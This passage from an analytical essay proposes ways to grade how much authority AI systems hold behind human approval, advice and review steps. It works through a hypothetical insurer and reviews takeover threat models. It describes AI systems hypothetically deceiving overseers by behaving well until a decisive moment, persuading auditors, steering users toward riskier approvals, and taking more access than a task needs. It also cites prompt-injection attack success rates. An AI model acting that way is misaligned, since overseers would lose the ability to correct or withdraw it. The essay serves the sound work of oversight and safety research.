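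- The boss knows the facts, with probability *E*. She picks her own favourite, whatever he recommended.
- Only the subordinate knows the facts, with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. She accepts his proposal.
- Neither knows the facts, with probability (1 − *E*) × (1 − *e*). They do nothing.

The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the boss learns the facts 20% of the time and the subordinate learns them 90% of the time, she decides in 20% of cases and he decides in 72%. In the other 8% nothing happens. Multiplying the probabilities is only right if her chance of learning the facts doesn't depend on his.

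The middle outcome is what Aghion and Tirole call rubber-stamping. The subordinate's favourite project earns the boss something on average, while refusing it earns her nothing, so she approves it and her right to refuse makes no difference.

A footnote in the paper describes an exception relevant to designing an approval step. If one of the projects the subordinate might favour would lose the boss money, and he can prove what a project is worth, she can refuse to sign until he proves that his proposal isn't that one. This rules out the harmful project, though she still doesn't know which is best. Similarly, a claims handler with no time to reassess each insurance claim could refuse to approve any payment that lacks a repair invoice.

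The model also predicts when checking is worth the trouble. Knowing the facts for certain, rather than not at all, is worth (1 − α*e*) × *B* to the boss, where *B* is her profit from the best project and α is the fraction of it that she can expect from his project. This gain shrinks as the software improves. If he always has a proposal and it is worth 95% of the best one, the gain is 5% of *B*, which is $5 on a decision worth $100 and $2,500 on one worth $50,000.

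A grader has to adjust the model in two ways before using it. First, she has to restrict it to bad proposals, because (1 − *E*)*e* covers good ones too and an auditor mostly cares about the bad ones. Once a bad proposal has arrived, *e* no longer matters, and the proposal takes effect with probability 1 − *E*. Second, she has to replace *E*, which she cannot observe, with things she can measure.

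The second concerns what the boss can know. In the model, an informed boss knows about every project, but a manager working from a software-generated list knows only about the options on it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI, points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still approve everything.

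### Approval that is too easy to count

Feng and colleagues give an example of why a nominal approval step shouldn't earn much credit. Under some AI companies' safety rules, an agent is rated more dangerous if it can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money. An agent that fails at this alone would be rated safer than one that succeeds. But if the first agent would succeed once its user clicked "approve", the two carry similar risks.

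Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, reach a similar conclusion using the theory of computation. They call a machine's question to a person a *real query* if the answer can change what the machine produces. The power to halt doesn't count, so a reviewer who can only accept or refuse is doing what they call trivial monitoring. For example, a driver does trivial monitoring when a route planner offers her one route to accept or refuse. A planner that offers several routes makes one real query, and one that works out the trip with her step by step makes many.

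The clearest case Chiodo and colleagues discuss is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a human driver at the wheel to intervene. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but didn't warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before it, which is about the time a person needs to react. The late warning was not the only problem, because the driver had been looking down for the last six seconds. But the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of her, and a person who only has to watch for that long is a weak safeguard. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that a badly designed human role may be as harmful as having none.

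Chiodo and colleagues believe that systems which make more real queries have the most potential to be safe. A grader could therefore count queries, but the count would be a poor measure of how many mistakes people stop. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a long exchange can hide superficial engagement, with many small interactions that barely change the result. It is still worth recording whether a person can do more than accept or refuse, because a handler limited to those two options can't raise a $2,000 offer to the $3,000 that the customer is owed.

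Financial auditors have faced the same problem. The American audit regulator, the PCAOB (2013), issued an alert because its inspectors kept finding serious faults in how auditors examined companies' internal controls, including how they tested the reviews that managers carry out. According to guidance from the Center for Audit Quality (2019), a signature on a review is, by itself, little or no evidence that the review works. Auditors are supposed to look at what the reviewer did to find and investigate significant differences, and at what she concluded. A grader of AI systems can hold approval clicks to the same standard.

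### Two scoring rules

The *graded rule* gives a stream partial credit for the bad proposals that people stop:

pass-through rate = 1 − (share reviewed × catch rate × share of refusals that hold).

The *share reviewed* is the share of bad proposals that reach a person. If staff see a random half of a bank's loans, it is 50%. If the software picks which loans they see, it may be much lower, because the software may report high confidence on the loans it has got wrong. The catch rate comes from planting errors among the proposals that reviewers see. The last factor is needed because a refusal isn't always final, since a salesperson may resubmit the loan or a manager may overrule the reviewer.

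Suppose the bank's staff see half of the bad loans and refuse 80% of those, but a quarter of the refused loans go out later anyway. The pass-through rate is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75), or 70%, although anyone who knew only the 80% catch rate would guess 20%. Repeated attempts are especially damaging. If the software may send a refused loan to two more reviewers, each of whom independently catches 80% of bad loans, only 64% of the first reviewer's refusals hold.

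When an AI only gives advice, the grader can use the share of its wrong recommendations that people follow as the pass-through rate. When the AI acts without review, the rate is 100%.

The other rule, the *cut-off rule*, is simpler. A grader treats approved use as unreviewed action if reviewers catch less than half of the bad proposals, and otherwise grades it as approved use. She also treats advice as unreviewed action if its switching rate on wrong recommendations is above one half.

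Both rules are illustrations, and the 50% line is a choice that other graders might reasonably make differently. Neither is a forecast of losses.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) also treats delegation as a matter of degree. Its design is for organisations that have a trusted reference method alongside the AI system. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the two recommendations, with a weight between 0 (follow the reference) and 1 (follow the AI). If the AI recommends paying $2,000, the reference recommends $1,600 and the weight is 0.75, the organisation pays $1,900. A grader could read the AI's authority from the system's settings. Averaging works for amounts but not for yes-or-no decisions such as parole. A weight of 0.75 also differs from a pass-through rate of 75%, which means that three in four bad proposals take effect in full.

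### An insurer with three streams

A hypothetical insurer handles its claims in three streams. For 2,000 large claims a year, software advises an assessor, who decides. For 100,000 medium-sized claims, software proposes a payment and a handler accepts or refuses it. Software pays the remaining million small claims by itself.

| Stream | Claims | Size of each | Total | Pass-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
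| Advice | 2,000 | $50,000 | $100 million | 10% |
| Approval | 100,000 | $2,000 | $200 million | 85% |
| Unreviewed payment | 1,000,000 | $100 | $100 million | 100% |

The 85% pass-through rate means that handlers see every claim and their refusals hold, but they catch only 15% of the bad ones. This is plausible, since professional testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would be a pass-through rate of 86% if every refusal held.

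The share of the insurer's money under machine authority depends on the rule the grader uses. If the grader takes the labels at face value, only the unreviewed stream counts, which is $100 million out of $400 million, or 25%. Under the graded rule, the three streams contribute $10 million, $170 million and $100 million, for a total of $280 million, or 70%. Under the cut-off rule, the approval and unreviewed streams count in full and the advice stream doesn't count, so the total is $300 million, or 75%.

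| Share under machine authority | Face value | Graded rule | Cut-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| By money | 25% | 70% | 75% |
| By number of claims | 90.7% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

Nearly all the difference between 25% and 70% comes from the approval stream. An insurer that wanted to look cautious could truthfully quote the 25%.

The 70% is the share of the insurer's money that would go out on the software's word if the software were wrong about every claim. To estimate the actual harm, the grader also needs to know how often the software is wrong. If 5% of the large claims, 2% of the middling ones and 1% of the small ones are bad, the insurer faces $10 million of bad claims. It pays $0.5 million of the large ones, $3.4 million of the middling ones and $1 million of the small ones, or $4.9 million in total. Over two thirds of that loss comes from the approval stream, where the policy says that people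 check every payment.

Counting claims instead of money makes the insurer look almost fully automated under every rule, because the million small payments far outnumber the other claims. Someone worried about the insurer's solvency should count money. A consumer regulator has good reason to count claims, since each one affects a customer, and a wrong decision about $100 can matter more to a poor household than one about $2,000 does to a rich one.

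The grader should also score wrongful refusals separately from wrongful payments. Handlers whose managers worry about costs may be good at spotting claims the insurer shouldn't pay but very bad at spotting claims the software has wrongly refused. A single pass-through rate would average the two and hide the difference.

### Choosing between the rules

Near the cut-off, a small change in the catch rate can greatly change the cut-off rule's result. The rule would put 75% of the money under machine authority if the insurer's handlers caught 49% of bad claims, but only 25% if they caught 51%. Under the graded rule, the same change moves the figure from 53% to 52%. With 100 planted errors, the margin of error on the catch rate is about 10 points, so the cut-off rule's result is little better than chance when the rate is close to the cut-off.

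When the catch rate is far from the cut-off, the cut-off rule gives a more stable result than the graded rule. If handlers catch 15 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 9% and 23%. Across that range, the graded rule could put the insurer's figure between 66% and 73%, and the company could dispute every percentage point. The cut-off rule gives 75% for every catch rate in the range. It is also easier to write into a contract or regulation, because it is clear what counts as failing.

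The graded rule is better for adding up streams, but a grader who needs a label for one stream can use the cut-off. In either case, she should publish the catch rate beside the result so that readers who would choose a different cut-off can redo the calculation.

### Average or maximum

The 70% is an average, which hides how different the streams are. The insurer could instead get the highest grade among its streams, which is how the ARC framework treats a group of agents. It would then score 100% because of its $100 payments. It would still score 100% if it paid one small claim a year without review and had people examine everything else perfectly. A maximum is useful for checking whether any stream needs attention, but it doesn't distinguish a company that automates only its petty cash from one that automates everything.

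Which stream is worst also depends on the measure. The unreviewed stream has the highest pass-through rate, and the approval stream lets through the most money. The advice stream is the best protected, but it has the highest average loss per bad proposal, at 10% of $50,000, or $5,000, compared with $1,700 for a bad approval and $100 for a bad small payment. A fraudster who could submit only one claim would therefore expect to gain the most from the advice stream.

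An average is also misleading if the streams can fail together. If the same software reads documents in all three and starts accepting a certain kind of forged invoice, bad claims will appear in every stream at once, including the one where people stop almost nothing. The grader should note which streams share a model, a data source or a vendor, and work out how much the insurer would lose before noticing that the shared part had failed.

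For most purposes, the average by money is the best single figure, as long as the report also names the stream that lets the most money through and the largest loss one bad decision could cause. For this insurer, those are the approval stream and $50,000.

The unreviewed stream might deserve a rate below 100% if staff get some of the money back. Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar arrangement, in which a subordinate goes ahead without permission and the boss can stop the project later, but does so only when the loss is bigger than the cost of stepping in. If recovering a payment costs the insurer $150 in staff time, it will never pursue a bad $100 claim, however good its records are. If recovery is cheap and staff get back 30% of the bad payments, a grader could fairly lower the stream's rate to 70%.

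### When software checks software

The insurer replaces the handlers in its approval stream with a second AI system, which refuses 90% of the bad claims and lets the rest through. Does this increase or reduce machine authority?

Far fewer bad payments go out, but no person can stop any of them. One grade can't express both facts, so the grader should give two. The *human-authority grade* gives credit only for bad proposals that people stop, while the *error-stopping grade* gives credit for bad proposals stopped by any means.

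| By money, under the graded rule | Handlers approve | AI reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals that no person would stop | 70% | 77.5% |
| Bad proposals that nothing would stop | 70% | 32.5% |

The change protects the insurer better against ordinary mistakes and reduces human control only a little, because the handlers weren't exercising much. If they had caught 80% of bad claims, the AI reviewer would have raised the first figure from 37.5% to 77.5% while lowering the second by only five points, making the insurer's choice harder.

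Labels can hide such a change completely. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever asks for its services, "human or AI", and base their levels on the user's role. In their example, a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, which consults a specialist medical agent, so the chatbot is the medical agent's user. An agent that must get its user's approval before every step could therefore have a low autonomy level even if no human approves any of those steps. When a report mentions an "approver", the grader should check whether it is a person.

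The error-stopping grade needs evidence about the particular reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier on attacks designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the stronger version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Improving an AI reviewer can therefore cause some new misses even as it reduces the total.

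Results also differ between products. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could turn a programming agent against its user. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access to the computer, and 5.83% succeeded when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. The reviewer seems to have stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With Anthropic's classifier on, none of the 720 attacks against each of three Claude models succeeded, but very few had succeeded without it, so that result is mostly about the models. Anthropic sells one of the products compared, and it notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer.

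If the AI reviewer passes doubtful claims to a person, the human-authority grade should credit only the bad claims that the person refuses. The grader should also find out who can change the reviewer's settings or switch it off. For example, Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. But a user can get around this by leaving the mode in which the classifier runs or by running the command herself, so the refusal restricts only the agent.

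### How companies could game the measures

Once a grade affects a company's reputation or its legal duties, managers will look for easy ways to improve it. The crudest is a refusal quota. Suppose 3,000 of the insurer's 100,000 middling claims are bad, and managers order handlers to refuse half of all claims. Handlers who refuse at random stop 1,500 bad claims, a catch rate of 50%, so the stream passes the cut-off and the insurer's share under machine authority falls from 75% to 25%. They also refuse 48,500 good claims.

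The remedy is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the catch rate, so that a reviewer who refuses at random scores zero. If a reviewer either knows the facts or is only guessing, the difference estimates Aghion and Tirole's *E*, the chance that she knows. For Anthropic's testers it would be about 11%, using the same rough false-alarm rate of 3% as before. For the insurer's handlers, a 15% catch rate is meaningful only if they refuse far fewer than 15% of good claims.

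Merging streams is harder to spot. Suppose the insurer has two teams of handlers with 50,000 claims each, and one catches 90% of bad claims while the other catches 15%. Graded separately, the weak team fails the cut-off and its $100 million counts as unreviewed. If the company reports them as one stream, the combined catch rate is 52.5% and the stream passes. Under the graded rule, the merger doesn't change the total, which is another reason to prefer that rule for adding up. A company could also split a $4,000 repair into two $2,000 claims so that neither needs a senior assessor.

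Companies can also plant errors that are easy to spot, warn handlers on test days, or send the planted claims to their best team. Having an outsider write the errors and choose the days would prevent most of this. The company should have to say before the test how it divides its streams and whether it will count money or claims.

The proposing software can also distort the measures without anyone intending it. Aghion and Tirole point out that counting how often bosses overrule subordinates is misleading, because a subordinate who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. Similarly, software trained on handlers' past decisions learns what handlers accept. Refusals will then fall, perhaps because the proposals have improved or because the software has learned to make mistakes that handlers overlook. Planted errors copied from last year's mistakes wouldn't show which had happened, so the grader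 should draw new ones from a sample of recently approved claims. More worryingly, Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent with aims of its own might gradually persuade inattentive users to approve riskier actions.

### When to grade again

Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one version of the agent in one setting. A developer who gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment would have to apply again, although minor updates could be approved quickly. A grade should expire in the same way. Because it also depends on the people involved, a change in their work can make it obsolete even if the software stays the same.

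A better AI system is a less obvious reason to regrade. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model by giving the organisation an AI system that sometimes finds the best choice. In the adapted model, an employee knows how good the system is and decides how hard to look for the best choice herself. The better the system is, the less she tries, even when she has the final say.

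In their simplest case, an employee who wants exactly what the organisation wants always finds the best choice when she works alone. If she gets software that finds it half the time, she halves her effort, and together they find it only 75% of the time. With software that is right 90% of the time, they find it 91% of the time, which is still worse than she did alone. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes do better with less reliable software. This is theory, and the numbers depend on the assumption that a person alone can always succeed if she tries hard enough. But the direction of the effect fits the evidence from recruiters and doctors, so a catch rate measured before an upgrade probably overstates the rate afterwards. The number of bad claims that get through may still fall, because the better software makes fewer of them.

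Workload is another trigger, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. If the insurer cut staff and its handlers' catch rate fell from 15% to 5%, the graded rule would put 75% of the money under machine authority instead of 70%, even if no policy or program changed.

Some changes look more important than they are. Suppose the insurer stops asking handlers to approve half of the middling claims and lets the software pay them. At face value, the share under machine authority doubles from 25% to 50%. Under the graded rule it rises only from 70% to about 74%, because the handlers were stopping so little, and under the cut-off rule it doesn't change. The insurer does lose the chance to improve the handlers' check on those claims by giving them more time and better information.

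## Which level shapes a system's strategic starting position

The insurer's 70% measures how much money would be paid out on the software's decisions when nobody suspected a problem. In a contest for control, people would be suspicious, so anyone using grades to judge the risk of an AI takeover needs to know how much authority the software would keep after its owners turned against it. An older dispute, over whether such authority would affect the outcome at all, comes first.

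### Would a capable system need a head start?

In a Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. He argues that they could win without being cleverer than people because there could be so many of them. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year. Those copies would be equal in number to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

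On this view, a poor starting position is not much of an obstacle. Karnofsky also considers a cautious world that lets human-level AI use only a tiny share of its computers, which he calls "in many ways even more dangerous". A system that broke into enough servers could copy itself, recruit a few people to rent more servers, and face little competition for them. A country could therefore have very low integration grades and still be exposed to this risk.

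In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that how much power people hand over to AI systems matters more than how capable the systems become. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its use in safety-critical work to lag decades behind its abilities because organisations and regulators move slowly. If they are right, integration grades capture most of what matters and will rise slowly enough for people to act on them.

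A critic replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still differ from earlier technologies, and that controlling AI will take technical breakthroughs. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for this view, because the AI agents broke in without anyone giving them power, although hacking was their assigned task.

Much of this dispute is about speed. Suppose a hostile system doubles its resources at a steady rate until it has enough to win. A system that starts with 1,000 times the resources of another needs about ten fewer doublings. If a doubling takes a day, its head start is ten days. If a doubling takes six months, the head start is five years, in which people could notice and respond. If people can stop the system from gathering anything new, it can win only with what it already holds. Nobody knows the doubling time,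 and it would change once people fought back, but this calculation shows why Karnofsky can treat starting position as a detail while Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as the main issue.

Karnofsky's assumption that the systems cooperate matters as much as his numbers. He uses it to answer the objection that rival companies' AI systems would restrain each other. If the systems don't cooperate, an AI system that runs a bank's lending gains nothing from another company's AI system running a port, so a grader could not add their authority together.

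Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, takes a middle position in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He lists factors that make a takeover more likely and says that removing almost any one of them would still leave some risk. He also agrees with a listener that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each deployment. Integration is best treated as one such factor, because a high grade raises the risk of takeover but a low grade does not eliminate it.

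### What the system keeps

Every level can face the same test: once people become suspicious, what does the system keep?

Loan software that lends without review gets the same grade however much control over lending it would keep if the bank came to distrust it. It may keep none, if the bank can close the software's payment account the same afternoon and let applications wait. It may keep almost all of it if the bank dismissed its loan officers years ago and has nobody else to do the lending.

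Christiano described the extreme version in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI systems and being unable to take it back, because they would have no other way to get it done and the systems would be strong enough to stop them. A grader can check the first reason today by asking who would do the work instead. The second concerns systems far more powerful than a loan program, and checking it means finding out whether the order to stop passes through anything the system controls.

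Some gains also remain after a system's access is withdrawn. Closing its account does not recover money that has left the bank, delete copies on someone else's servers or take back passwords the system has passed on.

### Unreviewed action

Software that can act without approval can use all its authority before anyone objects, so it is the most likely to matter in a contest for control. Armed forces are the clearest example. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about people using AI to seize power, not AI systems acting for themselves, but much of its argument is about integration.

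Today a coup needs soldiers who are willing to take part. Dictators depend on them too, and soldiers' reluctance to follow illegal orders has limited what leaders can do. Robots that obey one commander would remove this limit. They would not have to make up the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces could be kept from intervening. Forethought describes four routes to a military coup with AI:

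- The robots' official chain of command puts one person's orders above the law.
- The robots are secretly loyal to someone, perhaps an executive at the company that developed them.
- An attacker hacks into them.
- A small group secretly builds its own robot force very quickly.

The first three work only if the state has already deployed military AI, so they support the view that unreviewed authority matters, but the fourth does not. Forethought also argues that a few people with sole access to AI much better than everyone else's could seize power without any such deployment, by using it for weapons research, hacking and political strategy. All of this assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in those fields, so it applies to future armies, not present ones.

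The paper connects its argument to AI takeover at one point. A person who stages a coup might unknowingly rely on AI systems that only pretend to share his aims. His coup could succeed until the systems took power themselves. Robots deployed to serve a human commander would then be part of the AI systems' starting position.

The test gives very different results for an army and a bank. An army of robots keeps whatever people cannot physically disable. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a scenario in which military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it. The leaders' response fails too, because it depends on the same kind of systems. The bank's loan software depends on a payment account that someone else runs. Lowering that account's payment limit to match the policy and adding a daily limit would weaken the software's starting position more than moving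 it to a different level would.

Human approval would make a bigger difference in an army than it usually does in an office, because some illegal orders are easy to recognise. A soldier who has to approve each shot may refuse to fire on parliament, even if she normally approves every target. Her approval is a much weaker safeguard if she sees only a dot on a screen and cannot tell who is there.

### Nominal approval

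If reviewers approve everything a system proposes, the system can do as much as one that acts without review, as long as its proposals look ordinary. But when people become suspicious, a manager can stop the lending by telling the loan officers to refuse every proposal. This returns authority to people at once, at least on paper, and nobody has to search for an off-switch, as Knight Capital's staff did while their router kept trading.

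That advantage shrinks if the system has already won approvals with lasting effects. Accepting a bad loan affects only that loan, but an engineer who accepts a proposal to create an account with administrative rights allows everything the account can do from then on, and refusing later proposals doesn't remove that access. This can happen without bad intent, as when Claude chose an administrator role for a read-only task. A grader assessing starting position should track approvals that create access, raise limits or install software separately, however few there are.

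Suspicion also doesn't make reviewers good at finding bad proposals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discusses what Bostrom calls a *genie*, an AI system that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A genie might first describe its plan, which would make it an example of approved use. But a large, complicated plan has to be summarised, so people would notice a subtle flaw only if the genie pointed it out. The guide makes this point about a well-meaning genie that has misunderstood what people want, but one that meant harm could choose what to leave out of the summary.

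Reviewers with no other source of information can only keep accepting the system's work as before or refuse all of it. Whether refusing is practical depends on how much the organisation relies on that work.

It also matters when reviewers become suspicious. Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to mostly behave well, because good behaviour leads people to use more of them. He thinks there would be some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. If the first proposal that reviewers would recognise as bad is also the decisive one, it will be too late to start using their right to refuse the next morning.

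### Advice

Advisers cannot act, so an organisation can end their influence by ignoring them. But Bostrom doubts that restricting a very capable system to advice makes it much less powerful. He compares the genie with an *oracle*, which only answers questions, and a *sovereign*, which acts on its own to pursue long-range aims. According to the reading-group guide, he concludes that each type could more or less do the work of the others, so they differ as approaches to control but not in what they could ultimately achieve.

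An oracle has the same effect as a sovereign if its users always follow its advice, as with Sotala's never-wrong adviser. Bostrom also thinks the safety ranking of these types is less obvious than it looks, partly because some of them depend on a single person's instructions, so an oracle controlled by a tyrant could be worse than a sovereign with decent aims.

These comparisons are about what a superintelligent system could accomplish with willing users. The types differ in what they could do once users are no longer willing, which is the case the test covers. An oracle can do nothing if people ignore it, unless it can persuade them not to.

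The best evidence on how persuasive AI systems already are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The study included four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something neutral.

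The AI systems moved people about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | How far AI was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and they narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

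In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI system increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people's belief that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims they had heard.

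This is strong evidence that AI systems can out-argue skilled people by text, but weaker evidence about starting position. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers about public policy, and agreeing a little more with a policy is very different from keeping a distrusted system running. The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither had a detectable effect after about four and a half months.

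However, an adviser inside an organisation can talk to the same people repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues think the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI systems. They also warn that a system with its own aims could try to persuade its auditors. Studies have not found that telling people AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive, but that is a much milder warning than telling them the system may be working against them. An experiment could answer the test for advice almost directly by giving participants the stronger warning before the conversation and measuring how much of the 13 points remained.

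The finding about length also suggests a precaution. If an organisation is suspicious of its AI adviser, it could limit the adviser to short answers at human speed and have a person check the facts before deciding whether to switch it off.

Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, describes how leaders might be unable to stop listening to AI advice. He imagines competing governments advised by AI models whose moves come so fast that leaders are afraid to step in. He ran strategy scenarios on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had them respond to each other's moves. The results suggested that AI systems could trade dozens of moves a day, and that even models that understand the danger of escalation can be drawn into it.

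Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from a few scenarios and three companies' models. He also thinks leaders may be too arrogant, and too unsure of the results, ever to hand over strategy completely. But his argument doesn't depend on their doing so. If a rival government's moves arrive every ten minutes, a minister who takes a day to consider each reply has in effect chosen not to reply. She keeps the formal right to ignore the advice, but using it puts her at a serious disadvantage.

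Advice can also lead to other kinds of authority. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to start by being useful, for example by making reasonable policy recommendations so that more people consult them. Forethought gives the example of a head of state who asks an exclusive AI adviser how to get personally loyal AI systems into the army. Someone grading a purely advisory system should therefore check whether it advises on its own permissions, on buying more AI, or on the results of its own audits.

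### When nobody can afford to switch it off

The insurer from the worked example shows how dependence can differ from the grade. Suppose a large claim takes an assessor 8 hours with the software's advice and 12 without it. A handler approves a medium-sized claim in two minutes but would need an hour to assess it from scratch. A small claim, which the software now pays alone, would take a person ten minutes. If each employee works 1,600 hours a year, the insurer would need the following numbers of staff.

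| Stream | Staff now | Staff needed without the software | Share of the work that current staff could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 10 | 15 | 67% |
| Approval | 2 | 63 | 3% |
| Unreviewed payment | 0 | 104 | 0% |

Although the approval stream has people in it, it is almost as dependent on the software as the stream that has none. If the insurer began to distrust the software, its two handlers could refuse every proposal, but they could properly assess only about 60 of the 1,900 claims that arrive each week. An insurer with 63 handlers who click through proposals just as carelessly would have the same catch rate but a far better chance of taking back control.

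Dependence also changes how much evidence managers need before they act. Let *p* be the chance, as they see it, that the system is working against them, *L* the loss if it is and they leave it running, and *W* the cost of withdrawing it. If they care only about the expected cost, they will switch it off when

*p* × *L* > *W*, or in other words when *p* > *W* / *L*.

If *L* is $100 million and withdrawal costs $1 million, a suspicion of just over 1% is enough to justify withdrawal. If the insurer has since let its staff go and withdrawal costs $30 million, managers will wait until they are more than 30% sure. A hostile system could then stay in place without looking innocent, as long as it kept their suspicion below 30%, and making itself more useful would raise that threshold.

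The managers' threshold is also too high for everyone else. If the system could do another $900 million of damage to other people, the right threshold would be 3%, but the insurer doesn't pay for that damage. Regulators therefore have a reason to examine withdrawal costs even where a company is happy with them.

An insurer can delay small claims for a few months while it hires people. Hospitals, power grids and armies cannot wait that long, and a whole economy could not hire enough people if every company needed them at once. Christiano's worst case in *What failure looks like* is a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems go wrong together. He expects it in a period of strain, such as a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. Failures in some systems push others into conditions they were not built for, and people can no longer manage without the systems. He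 thinks systems that seek influence have reason to behave until that point, after which they have more to gain from controlling what is left. He adds that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see the medium-sized one that would have alarmed them.

Christiano's account is a story without probabilities, but it suggests a test that a grader could use. A company could run a stream without its software for a day, with ordinary staff and no special preparation, and record how much of the work got done. The result would show dependence much better than an emergency plan would, and the exercise would keep people in practice.

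On this evidence, unreviewed action matters most in a sudden contest, because it is the only level at which a system can use its authority without human cooperation. In a slower contest, the level matters less than how hard it is to withdraw the system. A system that needs approval has little power once enough capable staff are alert, but it has nearly as much as under unreviewed action if its reviewers are two tired handlers. Advice is the easiest to withdraw, unless rivals' speed or the adviser's persuasiveness keeps people listening.

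### Losing control without a contest

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control without a hostile system or a moment when people begin to suspect one.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and boycott companies, and partly because these systems need people in order to work. Wages have made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so businesses have had to employ people and sell them what they want. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and represented. If AI systems do the work, businesses and states have less reason to serve people, and voting and striking also lose some of their force.

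Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would bring this about:

- Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to companies that don't.
- AI systems are easier to copy and expand than a human workforce, so investors prefer businesses built on them.
- The law regulates and taxes human work more heavily than it does AI systems.
- People and companies stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace.

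The last of these makes withdrawal harder even before the software arrives. If nobody trains as a claims assessor because the job seems likely to disappear, an insurer that wants to go back to human assessors in ten years will find none to hire.

In the milder version of this outcome, people stay rich through ownership of companies or state payments but control less and less of the economy. In the harsher version, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems use these more profitably. Each decision leading there could make sense for whoever made it. An audit might find every stream accurate and every loss falling, even as the grades rose from advice to approval to unreviewed action.

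Widespread suspicion of AI systems may change little, because any company or country that withdraws its systems falls behind the ones that don't. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making it harder to agree on a joint withdrawal. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. The critic argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, that an AI system that really shared their aims might give them more control over events, and that it could even be a grave mistake to keep deciding for ourselves. The critic also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they appear.

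The first objection has some force, but it depends on knowing that the system shares people's aims, and staying able to withdraw protects them if they are wrong about that. People can rely on a system and still be able to withdraw, as when an insurer lets good software pay every small claim but keeps enough trained staff to take over.

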